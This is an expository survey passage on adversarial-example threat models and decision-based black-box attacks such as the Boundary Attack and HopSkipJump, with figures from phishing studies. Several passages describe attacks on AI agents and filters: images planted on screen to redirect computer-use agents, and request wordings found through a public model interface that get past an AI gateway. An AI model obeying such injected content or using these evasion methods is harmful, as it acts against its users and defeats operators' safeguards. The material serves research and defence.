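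$$v\,(T_s - T_v) > c_s - c_v$$

Suppose an attack is worth 100 dollars a day. A visible version costs 10 dollars and lasts two days, for a profit of 190 dollars. A subtle version costs 2,000 dollars and lasts 30 days, for a profit of 1,000 dollars. The attacker will prefer the subtle version. A defence that stops only subtle changes reduces the damage, but the attacker can still make 190 dollars with the visible version. If the attack had to go unnoticed to work at all, the visible version would be worth nothing and the same defence would stop the attacker.

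The licence plate is a closer case. Some researchers had suggested that a driver could alter a plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver would have a reason to keep the plate looking normal, since the police may stop the car for something else. But a misreading is likely to attract human attention, because people can review the photographs and anyone wrongly fined can go to court. Gilmer and colleagues think a driver would prefer methods that also defeat a human reviewer, such as a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud. Even to get past the traffic police, the altered plate only has to look like an ordinary plate, not match a photograph of the unaltered one.

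Two further examples fail for similar reasons. A cheque that a machine misreads as a larger amount will look wrong to the first bank teller who checks it, so traditional forgery may work better. At a checkpoint where an attacker must impersonate someone on a list, specially printed glasses fool only the camera, whereas a good prosthetic disguise also fools the guard.

Borji reaches much the same conclusion by questioning the usual assumption that someone might notice a visible change and report it. He argues that an organisation can't have a person check every input to a system that runs at scale, and that an attacker can wait until nobody is looking. Having a person inspect each of the millions of images sent to a face verification service would defeat the purpose of automating it. This argument is persuasive for fully automated systems, but less so for systems in which users can report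 what they see afterwards.

Attacks with small changes can still do harm, since an invisible change that preserves the content is also a valid attack on a copyright filter. But defending against small changes may not be enough, because a model that withstands them may still be open to the larger, easier changes that a pirate would try first. Gilmer and colleagues add that even a perfect measure of human perception would not fix the standard rules, because the rules would still lack an attacker who needs to go unnoticed.

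### Submitting inputs without changing them

The test-set attack, in which the attacker submits only unaltered inputs, is another example. Gilmer and colleagues recommend asking whether this attack would be useful in each proposed game. They found that many defences increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes the attack easier.

Some figures that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected illustrate the trade-off. An undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, mislabels 24.39% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, while two defended versions mislabel 37.44% and 35.98%. If errors are independent, an attacker who submits ordinary pictures needs about 4.1 attempts on average against the undefended model, but only about 2.7 or 2.8 against the defended ones. Gradient attacks show the opposite pattern. One reaches a 97.1% error rate on the undefended model, while another reaches 69.58% and 64.7%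 on the defended ones. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but the best model clearly depends on the type of attack.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore subtract a baseline when they score attacks. If $\xi_G$ is the attack's success rate and $\xi_{G_b}$ is the rate for unaltered inputs, the score is

$$\xi_G^2 - \xi_{G_b}^2$$

One attack in the survey succeeds on 45.4% of inputs against the Inception-v3 network, but the network already mislabels 23.81% of unaltered pictures. The attack's score, which accounts for these existing errors, is only 0.149. The score would be negative if the attack did worse than submitting unaltered pictures.

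Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, made test-set attacks for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably needed no knowledge of the model, and nobody tried to hide anything. The app has little commercial importance, but the example shows how easily people find errors when they can submit whatever they like.

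Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what such errors mean, and the paper includes his dissent. The others held that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and are shared by different models. The fast gradient sign method produces a single changed image for each original, so its outputs take up no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability. Goodfellow also doubted that an ordinary test set represents the conditions a deployed model will face.

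He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers appear. Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be an undefended model's accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs, and $a_1$ and $b_1$ the defended model's. If a fraction $q$ of inputs come from attackers, the defended model is more accurate overall when

$$q\,(b_1 - b_0) > (1-q)\,(a_0 - a_1)$$

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy by 5 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 40 is worthwhile if attackers supply more than one input in nine. In an example from earlier work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, the threshold for one defence was 7.1% of inputs. A second defence was not the best choice at any attack rate, although it was more accurate than the undefended model under attack and more accurate than the first defence on ordinary inputs.

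Goodfellow is right that a reliable method is far more useful to an attacker than a photograph that happens to fool the model. The pirate has one boxing match to stream, so the test-set attack gives him only one attempt, whereas a method that works on any video will work on his. But a reliable method doesn't have to produce small changes. Adding a certain border to every frame is equally repeatable, so Goodfellow's argument supports studying deliberate attacks but gives little reason to limit the size of the changes. The same formula also can't settle the question for a filter, where missing one image may do much more harm than wrongly blocking a harmless one.

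### Small changes as a research tool

Better reasons for the size limit come from outside security. Evaluating a classifier requires correct labels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of all possible images. If a change is small enough to preserve the true class, the new image can keep the original's label, so a computer can generate and score millions of test cases without human help. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. If the change is a border or a heavy crop, someone has to check that the content survived.

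"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" says that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the limit on perturbation size as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best defenses mostly trained directly against the chosen norm, and their benefits did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. That weakens the case for using the toy problem as a stand-in for security, but it is still convenient for comparing methods.

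Goodfellow also defends the study of small changes as basic research, noting in a footnote that it can expose shortcomings in neural networks and that the findings may later prove useful for security. His co-authors are sympathetic to such research and suggest presenting defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning, since errors that an optimiser finds are still errors and worth removing where possible. Borji thinks that errors under small changes attract attention because it feels wrong for a model to make a clear mistake when the scene has hardly changed. He regards errors under visible changes as equally important and perhaps more common.

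### Cases in which somebody must not notice

Attacks on AI agents that operate a computer may need to go unnoticed as well as preserve the content. Such an agent takes a screenshot, passes it to a model that handles images and text, and clicks or types as the model directs. An attacker who can place an image on the screen may be able to redirect the agent while its user watches.

*MIP against Agent* (2025) describes attacks of this kind, in which altered images make an agent follow harmful instructions. One stated goal is stealth, which here means evading detection or interference by the agent's own processing pipeline. The pipeline includes a screen parser, which draws numbered boxes over the screenshot, and often a resizing step. The attack has to survive these steps, but neither compares the image with an original, as a suspicious person might.

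The attacker in *AgentHijack* (2026) has more freedom. The user gives the agent a harmless task, and the attacker controls one visible region of a web page that the agent may visit. An attack counts as successful only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a configuration file changed or a service stopped. The attacker wrote the page, so the user has no earlier version to compare it with. A user who is watching might become suspicious of a strange patch, so the attacker needs an image that passes for something ordinary, such as an advertisement. If the user has left the agent to work alone, the image doesn't need to look ordinary.

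An altered input might need to be truly indistinguishable from the original if the agent's user knows the original well, as with a photograph the user took and expects to see again. Ballots may be a better example, because all the ballots in one contest should look alike, and a voter or an official can compare a suspicious one with any other. It was therefore sensible to ask about imperceptibility in the ballot study whose panel of election experts chose noise limits. Even so, an official who never compares ballots would miss some visible changes.

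Phishing provides the best evidence on how much being noticed hurts an attacker. A fake login page has to get past an automatic detector and then convince a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran two studies with 235 participants each. They trained a detector that caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages and made four kinds of altered page that got past it. Participants saw screenshots of legitimate and fake pages and rated whether each was genuine.

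| Phishing page | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| unaltered | 51% |
| with typing errors added | 85% |
| with small images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Readers noticed the typing errors, which were small changes, but mostly overlooked the large change of a whole new background. Only three of the 89 comments that the researchers coded for these pages mentioned it. The participants had no original to compare with, and many seem to have judged the pages by their text.

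Being noticed hurts a phisher, but the attack can still succeed. An unaltered page has a 2% chance of passing the detector and then fools 49% of participants, so it succeeds in about 1% of attempts. A page with typing errors that has already passed the detector still fools 15% of participants. This comparison ignores the work of finding an alteration that passes. It also probably understates how often both pages fool people, because Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, and people who expect phishing are better at spotting it.

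*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) avoided this warning by showing 126 unsuspecting people real pages that had slipped past part of a security company's detector. Most of the pages the company supplied were so crude that the researchers expected people to become suspicious, but a few well-made ones fooled nearly all the participants, including IT experts. A phisher therefore benefits greatly from a convincing page. The page must resemble a plausible login page for the company it imitates, which is a much looser requirement than being indistinguishable from one particular original.

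Human suspicion can also stop attacks that automatic checks miss. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every automatic check at five companies over ten months, but that recipients then identified and reported. The collection leaves out messages that fooled everyone, so it can't show how often human suspicion stops an attack.

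### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that this is why companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples in the research sense or to the use of gradients.

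In a study of a commercial phishing detector, most of the pages the detector couldn't classify confidently were unlike anything in its training data. Two researchers tried to infer how the 100 adversarial pages evaded detection. Yuan and colleagues reproduce the counts: 25 pages had changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping and 13 had no logo. A page could use several methods. Anyone comparing these pages with the real ones could see many of the changes.

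A later, larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. The researchers collected about 451,000 real phishing pages, tested seven detectors and inspected 6,000 failures by hand. They identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation in the real data. One attacker had replaced the lower-case "facebook" logo with capitals in another font. Others had removed the logo, which defeats a detector that relies on recognising it. The researchers also tested subtle pixel changes, but they added these themselves.

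This evidence has a serious limit, because researchers who look for visible signs of evasion are likely to miss pages with invisible changes. Such pages would look normal, and neither an incident database nor a manual inspection would be likely to reveal the cause of the error. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attackers could confirm which methods they used. Apruzzese and colleagues concede as much, and in the slides for their paper they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence shows that visible changes are common and effective, but it can't rule out invisible ones.

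Attackers can also be expected to use simple methods because these take less money and labour. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The query counts alone don't show the extra time the winners may have spent. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences that the researchers surveyed, only three gave monetary costs and none counted human labour.

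Real systems also contain more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers try to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and the final decision is not immediate. A change that fools the neural network in a later layer accomplishes nothing if an earlier layer has already blocked the account. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly argues that in some published "real-world" attacks, fooling the model would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a live system without malice, so it is unclear whether anyone else would have a reason to do so.

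There is less evidence about how criminals usually attack AI agents. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy agents that the company deployed to observe how attackers probe and exploit them. Decoys can record attacks that no user would have noticed, so they suit this question better than user reports do.

An attacker's access to a model is separate from the threat setting, so the lack of gradients in real attacks doesn't show how large the changes are. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see the gradients of a network intrusion detector and normally can't query it, which leaves them with simple blind changes. Where queries are possible, an attacker can still search methodically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who,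 instead of using gradients, makes several random changes to a file, queries the model, keeps the best candidate and repeats.

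## Attacks that see only the model's decision

Brendel and colleagues, who name attacks after the information they use, distinguish four classes.

| Class | What the attacker uses | How the attacker decides which way to change the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | the model's gradients | computes the direction exactly |
| Score-based | the scores in each reply | estimates the direction from small differences in the scores |
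| Transfer-based | a substitute model | computes the direction on the substitute and hopes that the result also fools the target |
| Decision-based | the final decision in each reply | works out the direction from where the decision changes |

The final decision is usually the top label, but for a speech recogniser it is the transcribed sentence.

To estimate a gradient from scores, the attacker moves the input $x$ a small distance $\mu$ in some direction $u$ and compares the score of the correct label $y$ before and after:

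$$\frac{F(x+\mu u)_y - F(x)_y}{\mu}$$

This is roughly the slope in that direction, and enough slopes give the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that going through the values one at a time would take 536,406 queries for one gradient on a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, so they use far fewer directions, chosen at random. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also describes a simpler search, in which the attacker makes a random change and keeps it if the score of the correct class falls.

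*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) classifies transfer-based attacks as decision-based, while Brendel and colleagues put them in a separate category because they need a substitute model. Some attackers train the substitute on labels they get by querying the target. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) avoids this classification problem by recording separately, for each of 164 attacks, whether the attacker may query the target, how much each reply reveals, and the amount and quality of the data the attacker starts with.

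Decision-based attackers usually have a starting input as well as access to the model's decisions. Brendel and colleagues assume that the attacker knows at least one input that already gets a wrong label, however different it is from the original. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees only the top label and has no substitute model or training data, but has one or more images that the model already assigns to the target class. If the target is "dog", almost any photograph of a dog will work.

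### Why a bare label is a different problem

Chen and colleagues describe the difference with a margin $S$, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The attack succeeds when the margin is positive. A score-based attacker can observe $S$ itself, while a decision-based attacker observes only its sign:

$$S(x') = \max_{c \neq y} F(x')_c - F(x')_y, \qquad \phi(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(x') > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

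As with the airplane picture in OpenAI's example, a tiny change usually shifts the scores but leaves the label the same. The function $\phi$ is constant on each side of the decision boundary and jumps at it, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, show that putting bare labels into the loss function of Carlini and Wagner's attack turns a smooth surface into flat steps, which give gradient-based methods no slope to follow.

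A short calculation shows how close to the boundary the attacker has to be. Suppose the boundary is flat nearby and lies at distance $r$, and the attacker takes a random step of length $s$ in a space of $n$ values. The part of the step that points straight at the boundary is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of crossing is

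$$p \approx \Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\,\frac{r}{s}\right)$$

The information in a yes-or-no reply depends on this chance. It is at most one bit, and it reaches one bit only if both answers are equally likely:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388, which gives these values:

| Distance to the boundary, as a share of the step | Chance that the label changes | Information in the reply |
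|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.1% | 35% | 0.93 bits |
| 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.17 bits |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.0008 bits |

Even a step a hundred times longer than the distance to the boundary changes the label only about once in 19,000 attempts if its direction is random, because nearly all directions in such a large space run almost parallel to the boundary. Decision-based attackers who want a small change therefore find the boundary first and stay near it. There, they can learn from a single query whether a step in a given direction brings them closer to success. *Sign-OPT* (2019) is based on this idea.

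Attackers need more queries when each reply reveals less information. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves, for attacks on language models, that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks about what the attacker wants to know. The same principle applies to attacks on other models. If an attacker had to find one particular pattern that moves each of 150,528 values either up or down, they would need 150,528 bits, and therefore at least that many yes-or-no replies. Attackers often need fewer because many different patterns fool the same model. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives a lower bound on the number of queries from the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which measures how uncertain their position is.

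### Partial scores and ranked labels

Many systems reveal more than one label but less than a full list of scores. Ilyas and colleagues define three "settings" of limited access, all of which describe what the attacker can learn rather than what the attacker may submit.

| Access | What the attacker gets | Example | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | all scores, for a limited number of queries | Clarifai's detector of sexual images | 99.2% | 11,550 |
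| Partial information | the top k labels with their scores | Google Cloud Vision | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | the top k labels in order, without scores | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last two columns come from targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues set k to 1 in the partial-information and label-only settings, so the attacker saw the top label and its score in the first setting and only the top label in the second.

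An attacker with partial information sees scores only for the top labels. If the attacker wants a picture of skiers to be labeled "dog", and "dog" is not among the top labels at the start, the attacker cannot see its score. The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of a dog and gradually blends in the skiers, while keeping "dog" among the top labels. Ilyas and colleagues used this method to make Google Cloud Vision label a picture that looks like skiers as a dog. The service does not publish its list of labels, and its scores do not add up to one.

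With label-only access, they build a stand-in for the missing score. They add random noise to the current image many times and average how high the target label ranks:

$$\widehat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(k - \mathrm{rank}(y_{adv} \mid x + \mu\delta_i)\bigr)$$

Here $y_{adv}$ is the target label, each $\delta_i$ is random noise, $\mu$ sets its strength, and $n$ is now the number of noisy copies (50 in the experiments). When $k$ is 1, this amounts to counting how many copies still get the label "dog". If 49 of 50 do, the image is probably further inside the "dog" region than if 30 do. The attacker can then estimate a gradient as before, but each estimate of the score takes 50 queries.

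Hiding one number, the top score, raised the median from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million. Part of that gap comes from the algorithm, since later label-only attacks are far more efficient. Suya and colleagues found that attacks using the top k scores, including an improved one of their own, did worse than the best label-only attacks. An attacker who sees the scores could ignore them and use a label-only attack, so this result reflects how little work researchers have done on partial scores.

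### Do deployed systems hide their scores?

Brendel and colleagues argued that decision-based attacks should be treated as a separate class, first because deployed systems rarely reveal scores. They gave face identification, autonomous cars and voice assistants as examples. However, they demonstrated their attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, that do return scores. They withheld these scores from the attack. Google Cloud Vision also returns scores.

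Some newer commercial models, called typed decision models, return little more than a decision. They answer a question about an input with a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale, and they write no text. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks one of these models, Jev, through its public interface, which returns probabilities.

The argument is stronger for finished products than for the interfaces that developers buy. Agentgateway, which screens requests to AI models, uses Jev to score each request and blocks those above a threshold. A sender may learn only whether the request went through. But someone who suspects that the gateway uses Jev can search for a successful wording on Jev's public interface, which shows probabilities, and send only that wording to the gateway. Hu and colleagues got a previously rejected request through the gateway by inserting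 a flawed argument. An attacker's access therefore depends on everything the attacker can query, including other services that use the same model.

### Are substitute models still a burden?

The second reason was that a decision-based attack needs no substitute model or training data. Brendel and colleagues considered substitutes cumbersome. They also noted that training a model on adversarial examples from several other models had defended well against transfer attacks in a 2017 competition. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adds that a transfer attack's success often depends on how similar the substitute is to the target.

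Even in 2017, an attacker didn't always need the target's training data. Ilyas and colleagues review work in which Liu and colleagues attacked a Clarifai model with images built using several ImageNet classifiers. Liu and colleagues built the images without querying the Clarifai model, but only 18% of their targeted examples transferred to it.

Transfer attacks have improved since then. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists techniques such as using momentum, varying the inputs and combining several substitutes. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) calls the transferability of such examples remarkable, but notes that transfer attacks, like known black-box attacks generally, do not guarantee success. Hu and colleagues tested transfer between typed decision models by applying the edits they had found on Jev, unchanged, to eight open models. The edits reversed between 34.0% and 51.7% of these models'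 correct decisions.

Transfer attacks also have the advantage of needing no interaction with the target, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) emphasises, whereas every decision-based attack must query it. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who can't query the victim's detector at all. Someone who expects a ban after the first blocked upload is in a similar position. A decision-based attacker, however, can confirm that an input works before relying on it.

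A decision-based attacker does not need a substitute model but often benefits from one, and many recent attacks combine substitutes with decision-based queries. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024), the attacker computes a gradient on a substitute and sees only labels from the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) also uses substitutes to guide a decision-based search, but notes that earlier combinations often performed poorly.

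### Hidden gradients and random outputs

The third reason was that a defender can't stop a decision-based attack by hiding gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a defence that relies on a softmax with an adjustable temperature T. With $z_i$ for the logit of class i:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design on the first one's scores at that temperature, and then runs the second network at T = 1, which makes its scores extreme. Suppose there are two classes, T was 40 in training, and the winning logit is ahead by 120. In training, the winner's score is about 0.95. At T = 1, the loser's score is about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Tiny changes to the image then leave the loss unchanged, so its gradient gives an attacker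 no direction to follow.

Distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues then tried the Boundary Attack, their decision-based method, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. The table gives the median mean squared error of the changes.

| Attack | MNIST, standard network | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard network | CIFAR-10, distilled |
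|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Taking square roots shows that the Boundary Attack had to move images about 8% further on MNIST and about 52% further on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have made the CIFAR-10 attack somewhat harder. It did not prevent the attack, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes the scores but not which label comes first. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling*, which is meant for score-based attacks, has the same limitation, since multiplying all the logits by a random positive factor leaves every decision unchanged.

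An attacker with full access can also defeat distillation by following the gradients of the logits instead of the loss. Carlini and Wagner did this and brought the success rate back to almost 100%. A decision-based attack has the advantage of working without any knowledge of the defence.

Brendel and colleagues also expected decision-based attacks to cope better with randomness in a model, but their experiments did not test this. Randomness that changes only the scores does not affect these attacks, but randomness that changes the label hinders them because it has the most effect near the decision boundary, where the attacker needs reliable answers. If each reply is wrong with probability η, it carries at most 1 − H(η) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. This limit is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10% and 0.19 bits at 25%.

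When replies are noisy, the attacker can repeat a query and take the majority reply. At an error rate of 25%, the majority of nine independent replies is wrong about 5% of the time. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution with Jev, counting an attack as successful only if at least two of up to three replies are wrong. Jev's replies vary little on their own. Hu and colleagues found that repeating an unchanged request reversed only 0.17% of correct decisions. Repetition fails if the defender computes the noise from the input, because the same input then always gets the same reply.

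Other defences target the queries. *PredCoin* (2021) presents one designed for decision-based attacks, on the grounds that some of these attacks defeat defences built for white-box attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls decision-based access the most realistic kind, but notes that these attacks often send up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, which a defender can look for.

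### Combining access with the five settings

Any kind of access can occur with any threat setting. The table gives an example of each combination where there is a clear one. Most of the examples come from Vassilev and colleagues, Gilmer and colleagues, and the earlier attacks that Ilyas and colleagues review.

| Setting | Gradients | Scores | Substitute model | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
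| Indistinguishable perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's attack | the query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet-based images against Clarifai | the Boundary Attack |
| Content-preserving perturbation | stickers on road signs | VisualJevBench | edits found on Jev and tried on other models | a line drawn across a handwritten digit |
| Non-suspicious input | printed spectacle frames | – | – | phishing pages that evaded a commercial detector |
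| Content-constrained input | malicious network traffic altered to look harmless | malicious PDFs bred by a genetic algorithm | emails against Proofpoint's filter | spam text drawn as a picture |
| Unconstrained input | unrecognisable "fooling images" from gradient ascent | "fooling images" from a genetic algorithm | – | unlocking a stolen phone |

The attacks in the first row use pixel distance to approximate indistinguishability, but some of their changes are visible. The spammers and phishers are in the last column because they could probably see only whether a message or page got through. The three empty combinations are also possible. For example, an attacker could design spectacle frames to fool one face recognition model and wear them in front of another.

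The threat setting also affects how many queries the attacker needs. The untargeted Boundary Attack starts from random static that the model misclassifies, then needs many queries to make it resemble the original. An unconstrained attacker could skip these queries and submit the static.

VisualJevBench fits the content-preserving setting, but it is not decision-based. It contains 800 images with four questions each. The model has to give the probability that a statement is true, choose an option, give a score, or draw a box around an object. The attacker may change only the image, by adding misleading text, adding false evidence such as arrows, marking the wrong object, or rotating and distorting the picture. These changes are often obvious. Zeng and colleagues discard any that alter the correct answer or remove the evidence needed to find it, so an attack must preserve whatever the question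 asks about.

The search uses the model's numerical outputs. For a multiple-choice question, it favours changes that lower the probability of the correct option, even if the model still chooses that option. With these outputs, the attacks reversed an average of 50.75% of Jev's correct decisions and used 7.2 queries per image. Without them, the search still had access to whether each attempt succeeded, much like a decision-based attacker, but the success rate fell to 38.63% and the number of queries rose to 13.6.

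Fixed changes, with no search, had already reversed about 36% of the correct decisions. The search without numerical feedback added less than three percentage points to that figure, while the full search added almost fifteen. Scores were valuable when the first attempts failed, but a large visible change was enough to reverse more than a third of the decisions without any feedback.

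## How decision-based attacks search for a small change

Most decision-based attacks start with an input that the model misclassifies and use queries to move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose each step using only the labels the model returns.

Suppose, for example, that inputs are points in the plane, the original is (0, 0), and the model misclassifies every point with x + y above 1. The decision boundary is the line x + y = 1, and its closest point to the original is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.707 away. The attacker knows only that the model gets (0, 0) right and (2, 0) wrong.

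The attacker can first move straight towards the original by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the midpoint between a correctly classified point and a misclassified one and keeping the half that contains the boundary. The model gets (1, 0) right, so the boundary lies between 1 and 2. It gets (1.5, 0) and (1.25, 0) wrong, so the boundary lies between 1 and 1.25. Each query halves the remaining stretch, which is about 0.002 long after ten queries. The attacker now has a misclassified point very close to (1, 0), at a distance of about 1 from the original.

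Moving further along the same line would restore the correct label. To get closer, the attacker has to move sideways along the boundary, and bisection does not show which way to go. There are only two ways to go in the plane, but for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the boundary extends in 150,527 independent directions.

### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues chooses the direction of each step at random and checks whether the resulting image is still misclassified. An untargeted attack starts from an image of random pixel values, and draws another if the model gives it the original image's label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

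Each round begins with a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. The attacker draws random noise, scales it to a fraction δ of that distance, and projects the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. If the image is still misclassified, the attacker takes a small step towards the original, which reduces the distance by a fraction ε. If the model gives the wrong label again, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise the attacker goes back to the previous one and draws new noise.

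In the plane, the sphere is a circle. A step of 0.2 along it from (1, 0) leads to either (0.980, 0.199) or (0.980, −0.199). The model still misclassifies the upper point, whose coordinates add up to 1.179. The attacker discards the lower point because its sum is only 0.781. Moving inwards by 10% from the upper point gives (0.882, 0.179), with a sum of 1.061. The model still misclassifies this point, and the distance has fallen from 1 to 0.9. A step of 20% would have been too long, because the sum would have dropped to 0.943.

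The attack adjusts both step sizes according to how often the steps succeed. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step δ, about half of the sideways steps should stay misclassified. The attack shortens δ when far fewer do and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts the inward step ε in the same way. Near the closest point, only very small inward steps work, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero. Many of the queries return the correct label. On a content filter, these would be flagged queries, because the filter detects the bad content.

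The result can depend on chance. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, it converged to two different solutions at similar distances.

### The results from 2017

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks, on 250 ImageNet pictures and three networks. They measured the median squared change per pixel value, as in their distillation test.

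| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| DeepFool | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Although the Boundary Attack sees only labels, it surprisingly found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack on all three networks. Its changes were somewhat larger than those of DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The changes are extremely small. On a scale from 0 to 1, a squared change of 10⁻⁷ is about 0.0003 per value, less than a tenth of one brightness level. If the change were spread evenly, saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it.

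The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to get that far on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool ran the network forwards about 7 times and computed gradients about 37 times, while Carlini and Wagner's attack did each about 16,000 times. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and at that rate 1.2 million queries would take about eleven hours. However, Brendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat in the image, but the model still classified it as a Dalmatian.

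In their test on Clarifai's brand and celebrity models, Brendel and colleagues cropped pictures to 100 by 100 pixels and counted an attack as successful if the service named a different brand or person, or none. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few pictures needed a squared change of only about 10⁻⁷, but most needed between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels per value. Some results had slightly noticeable noise, but Brendel and colleagues judged most of them nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

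### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails. Chen and colleagues noticed that failures are informative too, because if a step in direction u restores the correct label, a step in the opposite direction probably leads further into the misclassified region. Their attack, HopSkipJump, combines all the replies into an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction that points straight across the boundary. With φ equal to +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a correct one, as before, the estimate at a boundary point x is

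$$\widehat{v}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, B is the number of directions and δ is now the length of a small test step. Suppose the attacker tests steps of 0.1 right, up, left and down from the point (1, 0) in the plane. Right and up give the wrong label, while left and down give the correct one. Multiplying each direction by its reply turns left into right and down into up, so the average is (0.5, 0.5), which points exactly along the normal.

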